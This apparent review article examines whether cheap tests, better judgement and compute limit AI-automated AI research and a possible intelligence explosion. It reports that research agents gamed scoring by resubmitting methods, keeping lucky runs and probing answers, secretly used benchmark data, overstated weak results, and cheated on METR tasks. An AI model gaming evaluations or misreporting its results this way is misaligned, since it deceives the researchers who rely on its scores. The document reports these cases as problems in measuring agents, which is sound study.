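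The agents shared their findings, but each started from a different research direction. When the researchers didn't assign directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and did worse. This fits the best-of-n formula, in which the gain depends on how widely the candidates vary.

The 0.97 figure is probably too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the results they picked were partly lucky. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models from different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next set. Agents also worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

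Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, but the other worked only on mathematics. In the only attempt to use the agents' work on a commercial model, they applied one of the best methods, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the model's score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly.

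### Ten failures and thirty-minute tests

The next study used more scores, which made them harder to exploit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes or complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They trained a model with each method they proposed for about 30 minutes on one chip.

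The researchers measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% and the geometric mean is 43%. The geometric mean is zero if the method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, so an agent could not win by doing well on one benchmark alone. The researchers also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

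The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure. The best method closed 26% of the gap for agreeing with users' mistakes, the lowest result, and 96% for exploiting flaws in a scoring system, the highest. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

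Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after six hours. But the researchers could not test their ideas and revise them. They supplied about four ideas per failure, while the agents tried about 160. Even if both groups' ideas were equally good on average, the best of 160 should beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. So the comparison mainly shows the value of testing many ideas cheaply. At the reported $4 an hour for each agent, five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

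In an early trial on a much larger model, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the unfinished version came close to the released model's scores on these ten failures. This result is more encouraging than the attempt with Sonnet 4, but it gives little evidence about the model's other behaviour.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to score higher by chance, and others secretly used benchmark data. Undetected cheating may have affected other results, but the hidden benchmark makes it unlikely to explain most of the gains. Anthropic staff and research fellows took part in both studies and evaluated their own company's models. They published the code for both, so other groups can repeat the work.

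### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8 on questions with no automatic score. The researchers, based mainly at universities and the UK AI Security Institute, took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and extra money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

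The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, but tested them on small hand-picked or made-up datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents finished early, with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

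The agents could easily run a kind of test by sending their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers found many of the same faults as the original authors did, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents used this feedback badly, mostly adding caveats instead of changing the research. A review may also be a poorer guide than a numerical score, because a small improvement to a bad paper rarely changes the verdict.

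The study is limited to two papers, because careful grading takes an expert days. The authors knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Acceptance at NeurIPS is also a high standard, since the conference rejects most papers by human researchers. But a repeat of one project with another company's agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults. The marks were also too low for a small bias to explain them.

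Ordinary peer review would be a cheaper test, but very noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

### The cost of measuring long tasks

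Long tasks are expensive to use as tests, even when they are scored automatically. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what its tasks can measure, according to Anthropic.

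METR has few tasks longer than that, and it regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If a set contained only five such tasks, one lucky success would raise a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Adding tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. At $100 an hour, having three people each complete a 16-hour task would cost $4,800. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, tasks will have to be eight times as long a year later, and three people would cost $38,400 per task.

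The result also depends on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model passes a task in six runs out of ten, but cheats in two of those six. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if METR discards the two runs with cheating. Since the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, this choice can change the estimate a lot. METR did not consider its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

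### Wei's claim

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five conditions that make checking easy:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the score closely tracks quality
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them

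This is close to the claim that cheap testing speeds up design, applied to training. In reinforcement learning, a model can make more attempts when each check takes less compute.

The best comparison uses Claude Opus 4.8, which powered the agents in both the August alignment study and the main experiments of Kirgis and colleagues. The agents did well when they received a score about every half-hour and badly on open questions. But the two studies also differed in how many agents worked together, how the researchers organised them and what counted as success. Giving agents the same question with and without an automatic score would be a fairer test.

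The other successes are weaker evidence for Wei's claim than they seem. AlphaEvolve appeared before he made the claim, and he used it as an example. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that they can score, because otherwise they would struggle to show that an agent had succeeded. Finally, Wei's claim is about training, whereas AlphaEvolve and the alignment agents used easily computed scores to guide a search by already trained models.

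Some evidence suggests that AI also improves quickly at work that is harder to check. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding problems rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic also asked Claude models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At another 127 points, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

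Another copy of Claude judged success in all of these comparisons, so errors shared by both copies could inflate the scores. If AI judges prove accurate enough, they could make many more tasks easy to check, and Wei's claim would imply rapid progress on those tasks too. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewers were fairly good at finding faults, but the agents still could not use the criticism to improve their research.

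## How far better reasoning can replace tests

A designer who can tell in advance which ideas will work needs fewer tests. The Wrights replaced most of their propeller trials with calculation, and MacCready thought a short calculation could have solved the Condor's turning problem before he built anything. Writers on AI disagree about how much a machine that reasoned much better than any person would still have to wait for experiments.

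### Yudkowsky, Kelly and Amodei

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people use very little of the information in what they observe. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), flickering stars send about half a megabyte of data over a month and a half to an Earth with many more people as brilliant as Einstein than ours. Its people study this message for ten years before the next one comes. They work out that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the fifth picture they can predict what will arrive. Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

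The story is fiction, but it rests on a real limit. On average, one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could therefore pick out one of 1,024 equally likely ideas. Designers who test one idea at a time fall far short of this limit, because a failure usually rules out only the idea they tested. A theory that connects the ideas lets one result count for or against many of them.

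*That Alien Message* also concedes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. For example, relativity's and Newton's predictions for how an apple falls differ by roughly a billionth, too little for any webcam to detect, so the reasoner might think of relativity but could not confirm it from the video.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, but most laboratories close at night. He infers that the researchers' thinking limits most fields more than their equipment does. The closures are good evidence that instrument time is rarely scarce, but weaker evidence that experiments cause little delay, because cells in a dish go on growing after the staff leave, and the researchers still have to wait for them. Yudkowsky accepts that slow instruments could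 hold back a self-improving AI, though he expects the total delay to be fairly short. In one of his scenarios, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order within 72 hours, and uses the results to build molecular machines.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, quoted an earlier version of this scenario in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argues that nobody could discover how the body ages just by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations run faster, but researchers have to check them against the real thing at its own speed. Kelly still expects that AI could speed up discovery significantly, but he rejects the idea that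 it could do so in days.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He treats intelligence as one input to research among several, as an air force needs both pilots and planes. He lists five things that can limit its value:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- systems too chaotic to predict
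- laws and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. If each discovery had to wait for the one before, a tenfold speed-up would require unavoidable waiting to take up less than a tenth of the time today. But he thinks many important discoveries are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He also thinks people often miss discoveries they already have the knowledge to make. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

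Better reasoning can also make the remaining tests cheaper, for example by finding more effective drugs. Amodei notes that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and by Lehr's rule a trial of a more effective drug needs far fewer patients.

### Judgement as a free test

The three positions are easier to compare if judgement counts as a test that takes no time or money and has some fidelity. The best-of-n formula then applies. Suppose a researcher judges 1,000 ideas with a fidelity of 0.5. The top-ranked idea will be about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, as good as the best of 12 ideas chosen at random and tested perfectly. With a fidelity of 0.1, the gain is only 0.3 standard deviations, less than from testing two random ideas perfectly and picking the better one. Matching those two tests by judgement alone at that fidelity would take more than 60 million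 ideas.

Judgement is much more useful for deciding what to test. The table shows the result when a researcher picks the 12 ideas that look best out of 1,000, tests them without error, and keeps the best one.

| Fidelity of judgement | Gain with no tests | Gain from testing the top 12 | Random ideas to test for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 60 |
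| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 500 |

A fidelity of 0.1 is almost useless by itself, but it makes 12 tests as useful as about 20 would be without it. A fidelity of 0.5 makes them as useful as about 190. Good judgement can therefore replace most of the tests in a search, but there is still a strong reason to run the last few.

Existing data limit how high fidelity can be. If everything now known about a set of ideas accounts for only a quarter of the variation in how well they work, no reasoner can exceed a fidelity of √0.25, or 0.5, without new measurements. Yudkowsky claims that people are far below the limit, and Kelly claims that the limit is low in fields such as biology. Both could be right about the same field, but the limit and how far people fall below it probably differ a great deal between fields.

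### AlphaFold

The strongest case of prediction replacing experiment is protein folding, which is also the problem in Yudkowsky's scenario. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To measure it, researchers usually had to grow crystals of the protein and scatter X-rays off them, which could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from amino acid sequences in a contest whose organisers held back newly measured structures. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and researchers consider 90 roughly as good as an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

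AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive since 1971. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 each, repeating those experiments would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also relied on the sequences of related proteins in many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so the sequences hold clues to the shape. Amodei points out that AlphaFold did much better than decades of careful physics-based modelling. The advance therefore came mostly from learning patterns in past experiments, and only partly from reasoning about how proteins ought to behave.

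AlphaFold's developers also had an excellent cheap test, since they could score any version of the network against known protein structures without a laboratory. Few other problems in biology have so many past results of one kind, measured so precisely.

Some things still have to be measured. AlphaFold 2 is less reliable for proteins that have few known relatives or change shape as they work, and for predicting the effect of changing a single amino acid. Even high-confidence predictions can be wrong in their details, so researchers who need an exact structure still check it by experiment. Researchers also cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will help a patient, so drugs designed with AI still go through the same trials as other drugs.

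Kelly was right that protein folding needed a great deal of data, but if he thought it needed many new experiments, he was wrong. Yudkowsky suggested that if pure thought could solve structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed AlphaFold, although he meant a general superintelligence and AlphaFold only predicts structures.

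### Predicting which AI idea will win

Researchers have begun to measure how accurately judgement predicts results in AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The task was to choose the idea that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

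| Test | Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 published pairs | GPT-4.1 with paper search | 51.9% |
| 1,585 published pairs | The same, fine-tuned | 77.0% |
| 45 harder pairs | Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| 45 harder pairs | Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 60.0% |
| 45 harder pairs | Fine-tuned system | 64.4% |
| 33 unpublished pairs | Fine-tuned system | 63.6% |

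The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, while carrying out one of the unpublished ideas took 103 hours on average. If scores are normally distributed, an accuracy of 77% corresponds to a fidelity of about 0.75, and 63.6% to about 0.41.

In a published paper the authors' own method usually wins, so a model could score well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest 289 other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. Average accuracy was 81% when the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% when it did not, so the system may rely on such features a little.

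The comparison with experts is less conclusive than it looks. The system got 29 of 45 pairs right and the experts' vote got 22, a gap that could easily be luck. On unpublished ideas, the system got 21 of 33 pairs right, and guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about one time in twelve. Each of these 33 pairs set a new idea against an existing method, so always choosing the existing method might also have scored well.

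The untrained models were probably better than they appear. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and marked the answer wrong if the model chose a different idea the second time. Two independent guesses would score only 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% does not mean that the model was only guessing.

Newer models do somewhat better than chance without special training. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the better of two machine-learning programs in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, and GPT-5.1 did so in 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right in 50.8%.

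Other researchers have reduced the computing needed for these forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models, after fine-tuning, matched or beat frontier models, but it did not measure how much they help researchers choose what to test. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a program will do when run, using less than a thirteenth of the processor time that larger models need. However, knowing the usual results for a task was enough to predict many of the scores, and that knowledge doesn't help a researcher choose between programs for the same task.

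*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict the size of each effect as well as its direction. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight small tasks, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Five models saw the code and predicted the new scores. The best predictions, from Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance (a fidelity of 0.7), and the worst, from Kimi K3, explained 13% (a fidelity of 0.36). According to the table above, a fidelity of 0.7 would make 12 tests as useful as about 500.

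More thinking helped the stronger models. Given the same information, Opus 5.5 explained 35% of the variance at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest. This is a small, direct example of Yudkowsky's claim that better reasoning can get more out of the same data. Stronger models also proposed better ideas. When asked for improvements, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the score 88% of the time, compared with 52% for Kimi K3.

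The models still missed some large effects. When asked for a plausible change that would make the dog-breed program worse, GPT-6 Astra suggested a setting that keeps part of the program's model simpler. Opus 5.5 also predicted that the setting would do harm, but it raised the score by one standard deviation. All five models also underestimated the size of large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2.

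A fidelity of 0.7 is probably too high for ordinary research. Researchers normally try only changes they hope will help, but Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be harmful, which spread the results more widely. If the spread were half as wide and the errors stayed the same size, the fidelity would fall to about 0.44. However, they ran each change only once, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been noise in the results, which would make the models' judgement look worse than it was.

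Every run in that study had to finish within 15 minutes, so a researcher could have tested all the ideas. Judgement would save far more on large training runs, but nobody can afford to run hundreds of those to measure its accuracy.

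## Whether computing power limits AI research done by AI

If AI models learn to do research as well as people, a company could run millions of copies. The copies would still have to test many of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and new chips and data centres take years to build. Writers on AI disagree about whether the shortage of computing power would keep progress close to its present speed or limit it only after it had become many times faster.

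### What companies spend on experiments

Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about 10% of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The total is approximate because it comes from press reports about documents OpenAI showed to investors, which included a forecast for the last months of the year.

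The biggest of these runs produced GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of these ranges puts the cost at $400 million to $500 million, which is most of what OpenAI spent on final runs. A company that did runs of that length one at a time could complete only two to four a year.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026.

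| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the money went to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Outsiders don't know how much went to each. MiniMax's higher share depends on the uncertain cost of one video model, and without its video models the share would be about 12%. Chips are idle more often during research than during final runs, for example while people fix failed runs, so the final runs' share of the computation is probably larger than their share of the money.

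If a company divided its compute as OpenAI did and used everything left over from its final training runs for experiments, it could run nine experiments as large as those final runs, 900 at a hundredth of the size, or 9,000 at a thousandth. How scarce compute is therefore depends mostly on how small an experiment can be and still produce a correct result.

### How compute and labour combine

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. With equal weights on compute and labour, a common choice is

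research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both inputs equal 1 today, so research effort does too. The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, like lorries and drivers. Hiring more drivers soon stops helping a firm that cannot buy more lorries. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is exactly 1, research effort is √(compute × labour). The table shows how research effort grows as labour increases with compute fixed.

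| Labour multiplied by | Effort at σ = 0.7 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 100 | 3,200 |
| Any amount | at most 5 | no limit | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.7, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort only 3.7 times, and even infinite labour could not raise it much more than fivefold. With an elasticity of 2.58, the hundredfold increase raises effort 35 times.

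The bottom rows matter because AI could greatly increase the amount of research labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens over the length of a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the few thousand people at such a company. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level models will need no more computing power to run than today's.

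These AI researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips. A chip that is running an AI researcher cannot train a test model at the same time, so a company has to decide how to divide its chips between the two. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### Opposite answers from the same data

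In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they measured how much more of it the companies used per employee. If the relative price halves, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 will use six times as much compute per employee, and one with an elasticity of 0.7 will use 1.6 times as much.

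Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But a company may need larger experiments as its models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x allows for learning from small runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the largest gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

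The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while experiments at the frontier became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls by 90%, wages double and the largest training run uses 100 times as much compute. Relative to wages, compute is now 20 times cheaper, but an experiment of the largest size is five times more expensive. If a company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, its compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold, so it seems to be substituting cheap compute for people. But it has not cut back on experiments even though they now cost more, which suggests that it cannot do without them.

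The difference matters because research effort has a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers alone would cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data are too weak to settle the question. They had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the ratio of research to training compute never changes in their data, and neither does the number of near-frontier experiments. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimate would not be affected, because the method depends only on changes. But the ratio probably changed over the decade,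 as these companies grew from small laboratories into very large businesses.

The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, which put it just below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

It is not known how x changes over time. A constant x has no effect on either estimate, but if researchers learn to predict how large models will perform from ever smaller ones, x grows and the shortage of experiments eases. The evidence on small training runs suggests that such prediction works for some choices, such as hyperparameters, and fails for others, such as ideas that help only at large scale.

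### Davidson's replies

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems doing AI research could improve software faster and faster without more chips. Writers at Epoch AI doubted this. They took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that if AI research was similar, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

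Davidson objects that economists estimated these elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. The table above supports him. Doubling labour raises research effort by 38% at an elasticity of 0.7 and by 47% at 2.58, a difference economists could easily miss in noisy data. With 10,000 times the labour, the two elasticities give results that differ by a factor of nearly 700. The objection is a good reason to distrust the factory figure, but it applies equally to any optimistic figure from similar data.

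The economic estimates Davidson has heard of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap AI progress at somewhere between 2 and 100 times its present speed. He considers a cap below 10 times implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. This is his judgement after talking to AI researchers, and no one has measured it.

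Economists find higher elasticities of substitution over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent methods that suit the mix of inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. That may be too optimistic, because finding the best way to do research also takes trials.

He also objects that the economic studies count workers without allowing for smarter ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. A survey this small is weak evidence for the number, but its result fits the earlier finding that good judgement can replace many tests.

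Davidson's most important reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, and so run more experiments. This increase does not happen in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because better algorithms also make the largest runs more effective, so the number of experiments near that size stays the same.

Davidson answers that such experiments have been getting scarcer for ten years without slowing progress in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes growth rates that support the claim of scarcity. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's supply of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips can support falls by roughly a quarter every year. The claim that scarcity hasn't slowed progress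 is less convincing, because total compute was growing very fast throughout. Steady progress in those years doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, especially if many of the best ideas worked only because models kept getting larger.

Finally, Davidson argues that AI developers need only one way to improve models that uses little compute, which might be learning from small runs, collecting better data or writing better software around an existing model. He concludes that the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would probably not hold back an explosion in its early stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will at some point improve AI as much in under a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

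The formula suggests that compute would matter somewhat earlier than he implies. With a thousand times today's labour, research effort rises 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only about tenfold at 0.83. Even a tenfold rise would be a dramatic acceleration, so the choice of elasticity within Davidson's range affects how far an explosion would go more than whether it would start.

### Returns to research

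Later in 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill answered that the debate needed experiments. They also estimated the returns to research from historical data, and Chan and colleagues use their figures. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software quality doubles the effective number of researchers. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

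Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. The margins of error are wide, and only one of the three 90% ranges lies wholly above 1. They counted only people who published papers in each subfield as researchers, which may miss useful work in neighbouring subfields. Compute was also growing quickly in the years they studied, so some of the progress they credited to researchers may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower with compute fixed.

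Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that, if nothing else slows progress, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation depends on r and on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that the speed less than doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers made discovery only 1.6 times as fast, and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold speed would take about 32 months instead of 17.

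Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they do not think anyone knows whether they do. The group of 22 includes Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unusually well informed, but those companies gain from the belief that AI will advance quickly.

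### A threshold of 15%

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, avoids choosing an elasticity. It asks whether progress in AI is already strong enough to keep speeding up without any growth in chips or human staff. The condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. In the past, gaining a point has taken roughly 15% more training compute, and the economists assume that algorithms 15% more efficient would have the same effect. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

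Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and raises research effort by 15%. The extra research eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which is enough to gain another point on the same chips. Progress speeds up by itself if research effort rises by more than 15%, but if it rises by less, progress slows down unless the company adds chips or people.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and his co-authors used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They compared this with early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI. Claude's score had risen by 16 points in between, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

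The 9% is probably too high, as the economists themselves say. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and if productivity had only doubled over the same 16 points, the gain would be about 4% per point. Labour is also just one input to research. If it accounted for a third of the total, a 9% rise in its productivity would add only about 3% to research effort. But the gain per point is probably increasing, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

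The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper cites one estimate of ten times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain, and another of 1.5 times a year for small models, which would raise it to about 42%. The calculation therefore gives little reason to be confident that AI is above or below the threshold.

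Passing the threshold might also bring only a short burst of progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a process that uses half of the training compute, it can at most halve the total compute. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, which is also where agents have done best so far.

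### Limits on working in parallel

More researchers and more chips do not help with steps that must happen in order. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

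Trammell, also one of Cunningham's co-authors, sees two such limits in AI research. First, each step of a training run needs the result of the step before. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner. Second, a million AI researchers would have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model tend to think alike. For example, the alignment agents soon settled on a few similar ideas.

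AI researchers should still be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records immediately and need no training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together usefully. After that, the outcome depends on how fast methods for dividing up work improve. If these methods keep pace with the number of researchers, the usual predictions of an explosion hold. If they improve more slowly, but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly than technology in general, AI raises the rate of progress but does not keep accelerating it. Nobody has measured which case applies.

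The time each round takes also determines the shape of any acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time from one improved AI system to the next the generation time. Most economic models treat progress as continuous, so each improvement instantly helps produce the next one. Under some assumptions, capability in such a model becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if there is a minimum generation time.

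Suppose a system with capability A gains A² in one generation. Starting from 1, its capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth generation, but it is finite at every date. A continuous model with the same rule reaches infinity in the time of one generation.

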